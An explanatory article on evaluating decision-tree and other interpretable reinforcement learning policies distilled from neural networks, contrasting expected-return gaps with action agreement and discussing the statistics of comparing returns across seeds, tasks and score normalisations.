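# Measuring how faithfully an interpretable reinforcement learning policy follows a black-box policy: task reward and action agreement

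## Reference policies, interpretable policies and the meaning of fidelity

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions, guided only by a numerical reward. Training produces a policy, a rule that gives an action for every situation, and this rule is now usually a neural network. Vos and Verwer (2024) point out in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* that even a small network typically has thousands of parameters. A person can't tell from reading these parameters why the policy chose a particular action, such as turning a robot left.

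Some neural network controllers need checking before anyone relies on them, and a common approach is to train a second policy that people can read, such as a decision tree, to imitate the network. The network is the reference policy and the tree is the interpretable policy. Papers also call the reference policy a teacher, an expert or, in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018), an oracle, and they call the interpretable policy a student, learner or surrogate. The tree only approximates the network, so its user has to know how closely the two match. The usual ways to measure this are to compare the reward each policy collects when performing the task, or to compare the actions they choose in the same situations.

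### States, actions and returns

CartPole, a standard test problem, is simple enough to illustrate all the basic terms. A pole stands on a cart, and the policy pushes the cart to keep the pole from falling. The state is the information the policy receives at each time step, which in CartPole is four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The actions are a push to the left and a push to the right. Each time step with the pole upright earns a reward of 1. An episode is one run, which ends when the pole falls, when the cart leaves the screen or, in the usual version, after 500 steps. This maximum length is the horizon, written T.

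A deterministic policy gives one action for each state, while a stochastic policy gives a probability for each action, such as 80% for pushing left and 20% for pushing right. This matters when comparing policies' actions, because "the same action" is clearly defined only when each policy gives a single action. Vos and Verwer make their stochastic trees deterministic by always taking the most probable action, and the same rule works for a network.

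The return is the total reward of one episode, so a perfect CartPole run has a return of 500. Many training methods discount later rewards by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, the same perfect run has a discounted return of about 99.3. A reported return is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it is discounted. Vos and Verwer, for example, train with γ = 0.99 but report undiscounted returns.

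Two further quantities are defined for a single state. The value of a state is the expected return from there on if a given policy stays in control. The Q-value of an action in a state is the expected return from taking that action now and following the policy afterwards. Suppose that 300 steps of a CartPole episode have passed, the pole is tipping to the right, and the reference policy would push right and then balance the pole until the end. Without discounting, the state has a value of 200, and the action "right" has a Q-value of 200. If one push to the left would make the pole fall after six more rewards, whatever the reference policy did next, the Q-value of "left" is 6, and choosing it lowers the return by 194. With the pole nearly upright and still, both actions might well have a Q-value of 200, so a different choice would not change the expected return, but a count of differing actions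 would treat the two cases alike.

### Decision-tree policies

*In Search of Trees* (Demirović, Schilling and Lukina, 2024) defines a decision-tree policy as a binary tree with two kinds of node. A predicate node holds a test on the state, such as whether a pole's angle exceeds some threshold, and an action node, which is a leaf, holds an action. The policy starts at the top of the tree and goes left if the test is true and right if it is false, until it reaches a leaf and takes the action there.

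Vos and Verwer print a tree for CartPole that balances the pole with only four leaves. Here is a tree of that kind, in which *a* and *b* stand for two angles close to vertical:

```
Is the pole rotating to the left?
   yes:  Is its angle to the left of a?
            yes:  push left
            no:   push right
   no:   Is its angle to the left of b?
            yes:  push left
            no:   push right
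```

If the pole leans left and is rotating left, the tree pushes the cart left, which brings it back under the pole. The mirror case works the same way. When the pole leans to one side but is already swinging back, the tree still pushes the cart towards the side on which the pole leans. The direction of rotation affects the action only for angles between the two thresholds, so if *a* and *b* were equal, the first question would have no effect and the tree would reduce to a single split. The reason for using a tree is that a reader can work all this out by hand.

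The form alone does not guarantee this. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, built trees with about 1,800 leaves per drone for a simulated team of drones. A computer can check such a tree, and a person can follow any single path through it, but hardly anyone can keep the whole tree in mind.

### How distillation produces a tree

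Vos and Verwer trained their CartPole tree directly on the reward, with no network to imitate. Distillation instead starts from a finished reference policy. In its basic form, one runs the reference policy for many episodes, records every state it visits and the action it takes there, and fits a tree to these pairs as in ordinary classification. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, recorded 1,000 episodes per task in this way. Farooq and Iqbal took 100,000 pairs from 1,000 episodes.

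Fitting a tree means repeatedly splitting the recorded states. *1-2-3-Go! Policy Synthesis for Parameterized Markov Decision Processes* (2024) gives the general scheme. If all the states have the same action, the tree is a single leaf with that action. Otherwise, the algorithm picks a test, divides the states by it, and builds a smaller tree for each part.

Finding the best possible decision tree is hard (the problem is NP-complete, as *1-2-3-Go! Policy Synthesis for Parameterized Markov Decision Processes* notes), so practical programs choose one test at a time and do not revisit earlier choices.

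CART, the usual program for the job, chooses the test that leaves the actions least mixed. A common measure of mixture is the Gini impurity, which Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, write as 1 − Σ p², where each p is the share of one action among the states at a node. If 60 of 100 recorded states have the action "left" and 40 have "right", the impurity is 1 − (0.36 + 0.16) = 0.48. Suppose a test on the pole's angle sends 55 "left" and 5 "right" states one way, and 5 "left" and 35 "right" states the other. The average impurity of the two groups, weighted by size, is about 0.18. If the program stopped here and gave each group its majority action, the tree would match the reference policy in 90 of the 100 recorded states.

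This calculation does not use task reward. The basic method scores a tree on how well it matches actions, so one has to test afterwards whether the tree can also do the task.

The tree may fail that test because the recorded states all come from episodes the reference policy controlled. When the tree acts, a small mistake can take it into states that are rare in its training data, where further mistakes are likely. This drift is called covariate shift. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduced the standard remedy, DAgger. DAgger runs the interpretable policy, labels the states it reaches with the actions the reference policy would have taken there, adds these pairs to the existing data and fits the interpretable policy again. After several rounds, the data cover the states the interpretable policy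 tends to reach.

DAgger's extra rounds seem worthwhile. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) distilled networks into roughly 40,000 simpler policies, including trees. On classic control problems and simulated robots, DAgger produced policies with higher returns than behaviour cloning, which uses a single round. VIPER, by Bastani and colleagues, builds on DAgger and also uses the reference policy's Q-values.

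### The two measures

The first measure is the expected return. For a policy π it is

J(π) = the average, over episodes, of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ,

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ = 1 if there is no discounting. One estimates it by running the policy for a number of episodes and taking the mean. The value gap is J of the reference policy minus J of the interpretable policy. On CartPole, Ringer and Tokic measured a mean return of 500 for a network and 488 for the tree they distilled from it, so the value gap was 12 points. The network's returns did not vary at all, while the tree's had a spread of 59, which means that some of its episodes ended early.

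The gap can also be negative. On LunarLander, a simulated landing task, the same researchers' tree averaged 233 and its network 149. They suggest that the network overfitted and the simpler tree generalised better. This explanation is a guess, but the tree was clearly not a perfect copy, because a policy that took the network's action in every state would have had the network's expected return.

The second measure is action agreement. For a set D of states it is

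agreement = (number of states in D where both policies choose the same action) ÷ (number of states in D).

Once the states are collected, agreement can be measured without running the task, by comparing the two policies' actions in each state. The result depends on which states D contains. Farooq and Iqbal used 20,000 recorded pairs held out from fitting and found 97.9% agreement. Their recordings contain about 100 pairs per episode, so at that rate a tree would differ from its network about twice per episode. The percentage doesn't show whether those two differences are harmless or make the pole fall.

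When actions are continuous, such as motor torques, two policies almost never choose exactly the same number, so equality is too strict a test. One instead measures an action discrepancy, for example the mean squared error, which is the average squared difference between the two policies' actions. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) measures this error for a tree that chooses from a limited set of torques and imitates a network with continuous torques. It lists the error under "behavioral fidelity" and the average return over 50 episodes under "task performance".

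### Other things called fidelity

Interpretable policies that replace a network are only one part of explainable reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026; preprint 2025) reviews more than 250 papers published up to 2024 and sorts them by what they explain and how. Some papers count in more than one row.

| Kind of explanation | What a person gets to see | Works |
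|---|---|---|
| Interpretable policy | A policy in readable form | 88 |
| Feature importance | How much each part of the state mattered for an action | 54 |
| Human-readable environment model | States, rewards or dynamics in readable form | 49 |
| Expected outcomes | What an action is likely to lead to | 31 |
| Policy summary | Selected episodes, key states or overall feature effects | 29 |
| Explanation of a sequence | Why one particular run went as it did | 13 |
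| Visual analysis | Plots and interfaces for inspecting a policy | 10 |

Of the 88 works on interpretable policies, 54 train the interpretable policy directly and 34 make it imitate another policy. Asking how faithfully one policy follows another makes sense only for these 34, because the others have no reference policy in the sense used here. Trees are the most common form among the 34, with 17 works.

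The word "fidelity" has other meanings in other rows of the table. Altmann, Davignon and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Fitness Metrics for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, select episodes that are supposed to show people how a policy behaves, and they score the selection by its fidelity. They calculate this as the average distance between each episode's total reward and the selection's average, with more weight for longer episodes. Two equally long episodes with rewards of 40 and 10 score 15, while two with rewards of 40 each score 0. A high score means that the selected episodes had very different total rewards, which the researchers take as a sign that they cover the policy's behaviour well. The calculation doesn't involve a second policy or compare actions.

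Fidelity is also measured for feature attributions, where it evaluates a set of importance scores rather than a policy. Saulières mentions a benchmark by Xiong and colleagues that scores attribution methods on fidelity, stability and computing time. Saulières also criticises the lack of a unified way to compare methods in the field, so readers have to check which formula a fidelity score uses.

Usage varies even among papers on distillation. Farooq and Iqbal define fidelity as action agreement, and Qian and colleagues also report it separately from the return. Here, fidelity more broadly means how closely an interpretable policy follows its reference policy, whether in reward or in actions. "Value gap" refers to the difference in expected return, and "action agreement" or "action discrepancy" refers to the comparison of actions.

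## Deciding whether the interpretable policy is to replace the reference policy or explain it

An interpretable policy can either replace the reference policy or explain it. In a pole-balancing task, for example, a decision tree can replace a neural network as the controller, or the network can stay in control while people read the tree to understand what the network does. Evaluators need to decide which use they intend before measuring fidelity, because a replacement needs a high return, an explanation needs high action agreement, and improving one can worsen the other.

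### Fidelity and accuracy in rule extraction

The problem is older than deep reinforcement learning. In the 1990s, researchers were already turning trained neural networks into lists of if-then rules, which they called rule extraction. Most of these networks were classifiers, which sort cases into categories. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, proposed four criteria for judging the rules. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, gives the usual definitions:

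- Fidelity is the share of test cases in which the rules and the network give the same answer.
- Accuracy is the share of test cases that the rules classify correctly.
- Consistency means that rules extracted in different training sessions classify the test cases in the same way.
- Comprehensibility depends on the number of rules and the number of conditions in each.

Zhou's objection is that the first two criteria conflict whenever the network makes mistakes. Suppose a network sorts mushrooms into edible and poisonous. Of ten test mushrooms, it gets eight right and calls two poisonous ones edible. Four possible sets of rules would score as follows:

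| What the rules do | Fidelity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the network on all ten mushrooms | 100% | 80% |
| Correct one of its mistakes | 90% | 90% |
| Correct both mistakes | 80% | 100% |
| Copy both mistakes and add three new ones | 70% | 50% |

On the two mushrooms that the network gets wrong, the rules can match either the network or the truth, so any gain in accuracy there lowers fidelity by the same amount. If the rules in the bottom row dropped their three new mistakes, both scores would rise by 30 points. Accuracy and fidelity conflict only where the network is wrong, and rules that are much worse than the network can improve on both for quite a while before anyone has to choose between them.

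Still, the choice comes up in practice. Zhou cites several studies in which the extracted rules generalised better than the network they came from. Raising the rules' fidelity to 100% would have lowered their accuracy to that of the network.

Zhou resolves this by asking what the rules are for. If the aim is an accurate classifier that people can read, the network is just a tool for producing it, and fidelity is irrelevant. Zhou calls this rule extraction *using* neural networks. If the aim is to understand a particular network, which Zhou calls rule extraction *for* neural networks, accuracy is irrelevant. Rules that are more accurate than the network are even undesirable, because they don't show how it actually works. A person who read the rules that correct both mistakes would conclude that the network had recognised every poisonous mushroom in the test, and might trust it to classify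 more.

### Policies have no correct answers to match

Bewley (2020), in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box Agent?*, applied Zhou's argument to policies. A mushroom classifier's accuracy can be measured because each mushroom is either poisonous or not. Accuracy has no direct counterpart in reinforcement learning, where the task supplies rewards but doesn't label actions as correct. Bewley instead uses the expected return when the interpretable policy is in control.

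This makes the conflict harder to avoid than it is with classifiers, where it arises only on inputs the network gets wrong. With policies, it can arise even if the reference policy is perfect. A tree that differs from a perfect network in many states where the choice doesn't matter could lose no reward, while a tree that differs in just one state might drop the pole.

Equal returns also do not imply similar behaviour. For example, a delivery robot might be able to reach its goal through either of two equally long corridors. If the network always turns left at the fork and the tree always turns right, their returns are identical and the value gap is zero, but they disagree at the fork and pass through different states from then on. The tree can replace the network with no loss of return, but anyone who used it to predict the network's route would expect the wrong corridor. Bewley points out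 more generally that very different policies can reach the same overall performance, so even an interpretable policy trained to match the reference policy's return may be a poor guide to its behaviour.

Bewley therefore separates two kinds of project. Someone building an interpretable policy should aim for return, using the reference policy to get there and discarding it afterwards if they like. DAgger suits this well. If the goal is instead to interpret an existing policy, one should aim for some form of agreement and use the tree to study that policy. The form of agreement depends on which states one wants to know about, but the obvious default is the states that the reference policy visits. Bewley later worked on this second kind of project in *TripleTree* (2020), which presents a tree for answering questions about an existing agent's behaviour.

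Bewley concludes that a model built to explain a policy should never be deployed as one. Its purpose is to analyse behaviour, so scoring it by its return is also a mistake. A high return can even mean that the explanation misses the policy's faults. Ringer and Tokic's LunarLander tree, for example, outscored its network. That makes the tree the better choice for landing, but a poor way to find out what is wrong with the network, because it apparently does less of whatever lowers the network's score.

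### Papers that leave the purpose open

Bewley complains that researchers often train an interpretable policy for one measure and evaluate it on another, and includes a paper of his own among the examples. In that paper, he and his colleagues fitted trees to the actions of several policies for simulated driving and then counted crashes. The largest trees matched more than 99.9% of the actions in unseen data, but medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes. Another example is a 2019 study by Coppens and colleagues, who trained trees to match a network's actions in a Mario game and then measured the trees' reward. It levelled off at about 30% below the network's, and doubling the size of the tree at that point did not improve it.

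Recent papers often do the same. Qian and colleagues want to make the original policy more trustworthy, which sounds like explaining it, but they treat return as the primary measure and agreement as a "secondary diagnostic". *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) reports both and warns that high fidelity need not mean strong performance, but doesn't say which measure a user should prefer. In *ORCAID*, Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues (2026) set out to explain opaque policies with continuous actions. They measure the mean squared error and the ratio of the two policies' returns, and end by suggesting that their rules could be deployed in place of the network.

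Reporting both task reward and action agreement helps readers whose purpose differs from the researchers'. A problem arises only when someone has to pick one policy as the best. Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, handle this well. In their simulated mobile phone network, a trained policy tilts antennas up or down, or leaves them alone, and earns reward for coverage and signal quality. Their method first sorts each measurement into levels such as "low" and "high". It then finds common conditions under which the policy takes each action and writes them as sentences. To evaluate the sentences, the researchers turned them back into rules for choosing actions, compared those actions with the policy's, and ran the rules in the simulation.

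With two levels per measurement, the rules agreed with the original policy in 70.43% of states and had a return of 10.88, compared with the original's 11.08. With six levels and some tuning, agreement rose to 80.17% but the return fell to 10.10. Terra and colleagues recommend six levels for explaining the policy and two for replacing it, which is what Zhou and Bewley would advise. The differences in return are small and come from a few configurations on one task, so I would not expect more levels to lower the return in general.

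The two-level rules also show that policies with similar returns can behave differently. They achieved better coverage than the original policy but a slightly lower total reward, so their signal quality must have been worse. A network operator might care much more about that than about the total reward.

### Aiming for both at once

Zhou and Bewley both deny that a sensible compromise exists between the two goals. In *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025) nevertheless combine the two. Their purpose is explanation, but they train a simple policy, such as a linear one, to stay close to the reference policy and preserve its performance.

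Their objective has two parts. The first is the average advantage of the simple policy's actions, where an action's advantage is its Q-value minus the value of the state under the reference policy. An action that would lose 194 points compared with the reference policy's choice has an advantage of −194, and a harmless alternative has an advantage of 0. The second part penalizes the squared difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to each action, whether or not the difference affects the reward.

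The argument for combining them is that a linear policy usually can't copy a network everywhere, so we need a way to choose where it should be faithful. Dispoto and colleagues give the example of financial trading. Most of the time prices barely move, and whether the policy buys makes little difference. Most of the profit depends on what it does at the few moments when prices jump. An explanation that matched the network except at those moments would agree with it most of the time but fail to explain the decisions that matter most to profit.

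This is a good reason to give some states more weight than others, and Bewley could accept it, since he allows for measuring agreement only on states that strongly affect the return. But the advantage also favours some actions over others. Where the reference policy makes a mistake, the better action has a positive advantage, so the first part of the objective rewards the simple policy for correcting the mistake while the second part penalises the correction. This is Zhou's conflict within a single objective. It doesn't arise if the reference policy is optimal, because no action then has a positive advantage. But an explanation trained this way on a flawed reference policy may leave out some of that policy's flaws.

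### Running an explanation to test it

Some researchers challenge Bewley's rule more directly by running an explanation in the task to test whether it is good. Climent, Gnatyshak and Alvarez-Napagao (2021) did this for CartPole in *Applying and Verifying an Explainability Method Based on Policy Graphs in the Context of Reinforcement Learning*. They started from Hayes and Shah's 2017 method, which describes each state with simple statements, such as "the pole is falling to the left" or "the cart is near the middle", and records what a trained network does in many episodes. The result is a policy graph, whose nodes are combinations of statements and whose edges show how often the network took each action at each node and which node came next.

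A person can query the graph to find out what the network will do in a given state, when it takes a given action, or why it did not take some action. Hayes and Shah had checked the answers by comparing them with sentences written by human experts. Climent and colleagues wanted a test that depended less on experts, so they had a program query the graph at every step for the action the network would take, and then take that action.

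At first the pole often fell or the cart left the track. The researchers suspected that the original ten statements couldn't describe a pole that leans to one side but stays at that angle because the cart is moving. They added two statements for this case, one for each side, and the graph could then do the task.

They then trained 105 networks for different lengths of time and built a graph for each. The networks kept the pole up for the full 200 steps in 78.65% of runs, and the graphs did so in 78.16%. A mixed policy, which chose at random between the network and the graph at every step, succeeded in 72.95% of runs. When random actions replaced the graph's actions in the mixture, the success rate fell to 5.54%.

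The mixture shows that the graph's actions rarely disrupt what the network is doing, but not that the two choose the same actions, because another competent controller might also have passed this test. Their behaviour differed quite a lot. Across runs, the correlation between movement under the network and under the graph was 0.26 for the cart and 0.55 for the pole. Climent and colleagues conclude that the graph roughly describes the network's general behaviour but may not explain individual runs precisely.

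For networks trained for 10,000 to 40,000 steps, the graphs succeeded in over 80% of runs and the networks in less than 80%. The researchers took this as a sign that the graphs generalise well. By Zhou's standard it is a warning, because a graph that succeeds where its network fails does not reproduce all of the network's failures.

Bewley's rule seems too strict if it bans running explanations at all. The run exposed a missing concept that the comparison with experts' sentences had not revealed. An agreement score might also have missed it. If the pole seldom leans without rotating, a graph that got all such states wrong could still match the network almost everywhere, but when the graph is run, those few errors make the pole fall.

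Bewley's reasons for the rule still limit what we can conclude from running an explanation. A failed run may be due to covariate shift, as it probably was for the largest driving trees, which described the original drivers' choices almost perfectly but crashed more often than smaller trees. A successful run is weak evidence of faithfulness, because many policies can do the task. Terra and colleagues argue that their explanations for MountainCar, in which a car must build momentum to climb a hill, are more trustworthy because rules made from them can complete the task. This shows that the explanations describe a workable way up the hill, which might not be the one the network uses. So it makes sense to run an explanation to see where its behaviour departs from the reference policy's, but not to choose between explanations by their return.

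Lopez-Miguel and colleagues avoid this difficulty by running rules alongside the network. They take a rule extracted from the network, mirror it so that it applies to the opposite situation, and let it override the network there. If the return goes up, the network was handling that situation badly. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, 14% of their attempts raised the return, by up to 2.9%. Return is a valid measure here, even though the aim is to understand the network, because they compare the network with and without the override.

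Another reason to want a tree is to prove that a controller has some property, such as never letting the pole fall. The proof applies to the tree, not the network. If the tree will be the controller, it is a replacement and must also earn a good return. If people want to use the proof to draw conclusions about the network, they first need to know how closely the tree's actions match the network's.

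| Purpose | Measure needed first | Use of the other measure |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the reference policy | Expected return of the interpretable policy | Agreement can help to locate the cause of a low return |
| Explain the reference policy | Action agreement, or action discrepancy for continuous actions, on the states in question | A test run can reveal gaps, and a return above the reference policy's is also a mismatch |
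| Prove properties of a tree that will be in control | Expected return, alongside the proof | Agreement is not needed |
| Use a proof about the tree to learn about the reference policy | Action agreement on the states the reference policy visits | Return cannot show that the proof carries over |

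## Comparing task reward

The value gap is the difference between two averages, each taken over a limited number of episodes. Even identical policies can therefore show a gap by chance, and a large one if they are tested carelessly.

### Running both policies on the same task

The two policies should be tested on exactly the same task, including the same software version. LunarLander, for example, is part of Gymnasium, a library of standard test problems, and has had several versions. According to Gymnasium's *Lunar Lander* page, version 1 added ten points for each leg that touches the ground and a harder initial push, and version 2 began to count the energy spent. If someone tested a tree on one version and took the network's return from a paper that used another, the returns could differ even if the two policies always chose the same action.

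Both returns should also use the task's own rewards. Training programs often rescale rewards or clip them to a narrow range, which can help a network learn but changes the total. In LunarLander, a crash subtracts 100 points and firing the main engine subtracts 0.3 points per frame. With rewards clipped to between −1 and 1, a crash would lose only 1 point, the same as firing the engine for a little over three frames. Stable-Baselines3's *Evaluation Helper*, the manual page for a common testing function, warns that such changes affect the results if they remain in place during the test.

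The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises freezing the policy before testing and switching off random exploration, unless the stochastic policy is the one under study. This choice can affect the comparison more than the tree does. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, tested the same trained networks both ways on levels of a mining game unseen in training. When the networks sampled actions according to their own probabilities, they averaged 5.93. When they always took the most probable action, they averaged 0.60, less than the 1.17 of a policy that acts entirely at random. A tree that perfectly copied the most probable action would therefore have a value gap of zero against the network that always takes that action and 5.33 against the network that samples. The tree should be compared with the version it is meant to replace or explain.

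### Using the same random events

LunarLander starts each episode with a random push, and some pushes are presumably harder to recover from than others. If the tree happens to get the harder ones, it will look worse than it is. An evaluator can avoid this by giving both policies the same random seed, the number that determines a program's random events, so that they get the same pushes. The evaluator then subtracts one policy's return from the other's in each episode and averages the differences.

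Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, works out how much this helps. With n pairs, the variance of the average difference is

(s₁² + s₂² − 2ρs₁s₂) ÷ n,

where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the two policies' returns and ρ is the correlation between them. Suppose both standard deviations are 30 points and there are 100 pairs. The standard error of the difference, which is the square root of this variance, is 4.2 points if the returns are uncorrelated and 1.3 points if the correlation is 0.9.

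As an example, Sharma simulates an economy with and without a universal basic income, using the same 22 seeds for both. The basic income changed a measure of wealth inequality by −0.039. Analysing the runs in pairs gave a 95% confidence interval of −0.052 to −0.027. Treating the runs as unrelated gave an interval of −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero, so that analysis would not have detected an effect.

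The seeds in that example also fixed how the simulated government learned, so the correlations were unusually high, mostly above 0.9. Two finished policies share only the starting state and the task's random events, and they may soon reach different states, so their correlation may be lower. Pairing does not change the precision of the estimate if the correlation is zero, and it makes the estimate less precise if the correlation is negative.

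### How many episodes and how many trees

A second source of chance is the fitting of the tree. Different recorded episodes produce different trees, and some of these will do better than others. If n trees each run for m episodes, the variance of their average return is

σ²/n + v/(nm),

where σ² is the variance between trees and v the variance between episodes of one tree. Suppose that trees typically differ by 3 points and episodes by 30. One tree tested for 10,000 episodes gives a standard error of 3.0 points. Ten trees tested for 100 episodes each give 1.3 points, with a tenth of the episodes. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, make the same point about classifiers: a larger test set reduces only the noise from testing, and only more training runs can reduce the rest.

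Someone who has already chosen a tree to control a machine only needs to know how well that tree performs, and can measure this by running it for more episodes. A claim about the method that produced the tree requires testing several trees.

Researchers disagree about how many training runs are enough. *CRAX* (2026) presents 20 runs of each method on eight simulated robot tasks. The 95% interval shrank from about 90% of the mean score with two runs to 40% with three and 22% with five, and changed little after that. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three runs than with 20 because the first three happened to have similar scores. *Position* (2024), a paper on the limits of benchmarking, recommends at least 100 runs before trusting intervals from bootstrapping, which repeatedly resamples the results. Both papers cover policies trained from scratch by reinforcement learning. Fitting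 a tree to recorded actions usually takes much less computation, so there is little reason to stop at three runs.

### Gaps, ratios and rescaled scores

A reader can't tell whether a value gap of 12 points is large without knowing the scale of the task, so researchers often convert returns into percentages. The common measures are as follows, with J for the expected return:

| Measure | Formula |
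|---|---|
| Value gap | J(reference) − J(interpretable) |
| Absolute value gap | The value gap without its sign |
| Ratio | J(interpretable) ÷ J(reference) |
| Rescaled score | (J(interpretable) − J(random)) ÷ (J(reference) − J(random)) |

The absolute gap treats a gain and a loss alike, which suits a tree meant to explain the network but not one meant to replace it. It also prevents gains and losses from cancelling when results are averaged over several trees. If one tree earns 10 points more than the network and another earns 10 points less, their average gap is zero, but their average absolute gap is 10. Noise pushes the absolute gap upwards, so even a perfect copy will show a gap above zero unless the episodes are exactly paired.

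A study of prototypes shows what can go wrong with the ratio. In *Towards Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-Friendly Prototypes*, Kenny, Tucker and Shah (2023) had introduced a wrapper that goes around a trained network. It keeps the part of the network that turns a state into a list of numbers, but replaces the last layer. The new layer compares the current state with prototypes, which are example states that each stand for an action such as braking, and the action depends on how similar the state is to each of them. A person can then look at the examples to see why the car braked, although the first part of the network remains opaque. People chose the original prototypes by hand. Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, select them automatically from recorded states, and compare the wrapped policy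 with the original network on six tasks:

| Task | Interpretable policy | Reference policy | Value gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Racing | 220.91 ± 0.85 | 219.56 ± 0.85 | −1.35 | 100.6% |
| BipedalWalker | 312.10 ± 0.17 | 312.32 ± 0.21 | 0.22 | 99.9% |
| HumanoidStandup | 75,112.60 ± 840.25 | 74,930.50 ± 837.61 | −182.10 | 100.2% |
| Pong | 14.96 ± 0.45 | 12.07 ± 0.39 | −2.89 | 123.9% |
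| LunarLander | 218.01 ± 1.47 | 214.75 ± 1.08 | −3.26 | 101.5% |
| Acrobot | −83.12 ± 2.39 | −85.54 ± 3.37 | −2.42 | 97.2% |

The interpretable policy did slightly better than the reference policy on Acrobot, even though its ratio there is its lowest on any task. Acrobot is a pair of linked rods that has to swing its free end above a line, and the policy loses a point for every step before it succeeds. The interpretable policy needed about 83 steps and the reference policy about 86. When both returns are negative, the better one has the smaller absolute value, so the better policy's ratio is below 100%.

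The ratio depends on where the task's designers put zero. If they gave every Acrobot policy a bonus of 100 points per episode, the two returns would be 16.88 and 14.46 and the ratio would be 117%. The policies would be the same, and the value gap would still be −2.42. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), which introduced a set of Atari games as a test for learning programs, noted this defect in scores that use a single reference value. In the game Freeway, a random policy scores close to zero, so dividing by its score turned ordinary results of 10 to 20 points into scores in the thousands.

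*Absolute Policy Optimization* (2023) adjusts a similar formula by inverting the fraction when both terms are negative. This would give Acrobot a score of 103%. But the adjustment fails if only the reference policy's term is negative. If the reference policy's term is −10, an interpretable policy at −1 would score 1,000%, while a better one at +1 would score −10%.

Rescaling returns between those of a random policy and the reference policy removes the effect of the zero point, because a constant added to every policy's return cancels out. A score of 0 means no better than chance, and 1 means as good as the reference policy. Kohler and colleagues scored their distilled policies this way, averaging 100 episodes for each. For Acrobot, we can use the lowest possible return as a rough substitute for the random policy's. According to Gymnasium's *Acrobot* page, episodes stop after 500 steps in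 the current version and stopped after 200 in the first, so the lowest return is −500 or −200. The interpretable policy then scores 100.6% or 102.1%, respectively, correctly above 100% because its return is higher than the reference policy's.

The choice of floor greatly changes the scores of worse policies. A policy that needed 20 more steps than the network would score 95% with the lower floor and 83% with the higher one. Keshari therefore recommends measuring the random policy's return on the same levels and with the same program used for the trained policy, which takes only minutes.

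Rescaling also breaks down when the reference policy scores about the same as a random policy. In Heist, another of Keshari's games, the trained networks averaged 2.88 on new levels and the random policy 3.15. An interpretable policy with a return of 3.38 would beat the networks by half a point but have a rescaled score of −85%. *Knowledge-Guided Manipulation Using Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) clips rescaled scores to between 0 and 1, which can hide differences between policies. On Pong, clipping would give the interpretable policy the same score as the network, although its return was almost three points higher. The safest practice is to print both raw returns next to any percentage.

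### Is the difference real?

In LunarLander, the interpretable policy's average reward was 3.26 points higher than the network's. Whether this difference is more than chance depends on the figures after the ± signs, which Vamshi and Yang describe in two ways. They call them standard deviations when describing the training, but call the same kind of figure a standard error when discussing HumanoidStandup. A standard deviation measures how much individual results vary, while a standard error measures how uncertain their average is and equals the standard deviation divided by √n for n independent results.

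They trained and tested the wrapper five times, with 30 episodes each time. If 1.47 and 1.08 are standard errors, the standard error of the difference is √(1.47² + 1.08²) = 1.82, and the lead of 3.26 is about 1.8 standard errors. If they are standard deviations over the five runs, we have to divide by √5, which gives 0.82, and the lead is about 4 standard errors. The usual intervals for five runs, which allow for the uncertainty in the spread itself, are:

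| Reading of the ± figures | Lead in standard errors | 95% interval for the lead | 90% interval for the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard errors | 1.8 | −1.0 to 7.5 | −0.2 to 6.7 |
| Standard deviations over five runs | 4.0 | 1.3 to 5.2 | 1.7 to 4.8 |

The difference could easily be chance on the first reading, but on the second the interpretable policy is almost certainly better. The figures seem unlikely to be standard deviations between single episodes, because one crash would change an episode's return by far more than a point or two.

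These intervals treat the two sets of runs as independent. Vamshi and Yang used the same random seeds for all methods, so a paired analysis might give narrower intervals, but it would require the individual results. The reference policy is a single trained network, so its spread comes only from differences between test episodes. The wrapper was retrained for each run, but apparently with the same prototypes, so its spread leaves out any variation from selecting them.

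*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) advises against reporting standard errors. It recommends confidence intervals for the average, or standard deviations to show how much individual policies vary. Either would have prevented the confusion here if correctly labeled.

### Showing that two returns are practically equal

If the first reading is correct, the difference is not statistically significant. This doesn't show that the policies perform equally well, because the same interval also includes a lead of 7 points. Small or noisy experiments seldom find a significant difference, so if a nonsignificant result were enough to show equality, running fewer episodes would make equality easier to show.

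Knopov and Shvai report that one of them had this problem when he compared two ways of training an image model, with two runs each. The methods' scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, differed by less than 0.006, but a test for equality within 0.01 was inconclusive. In their later simulations, the test had about a 3% chance of a positive result with two runs per method, and even two identical methods would have needed 12 runs each for an 80% chance.

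The "two one-sided tests" procedure starts from a margin δ, the largest difference in return that would not matter in practice. It separately tests the claims that the interpretable policy is worse by at least δ and that it is better by at least δ. If the data reject both, the returns are equivalent within the margin. At the usual 5% level, this gives the same answer as checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between −δ and δ.

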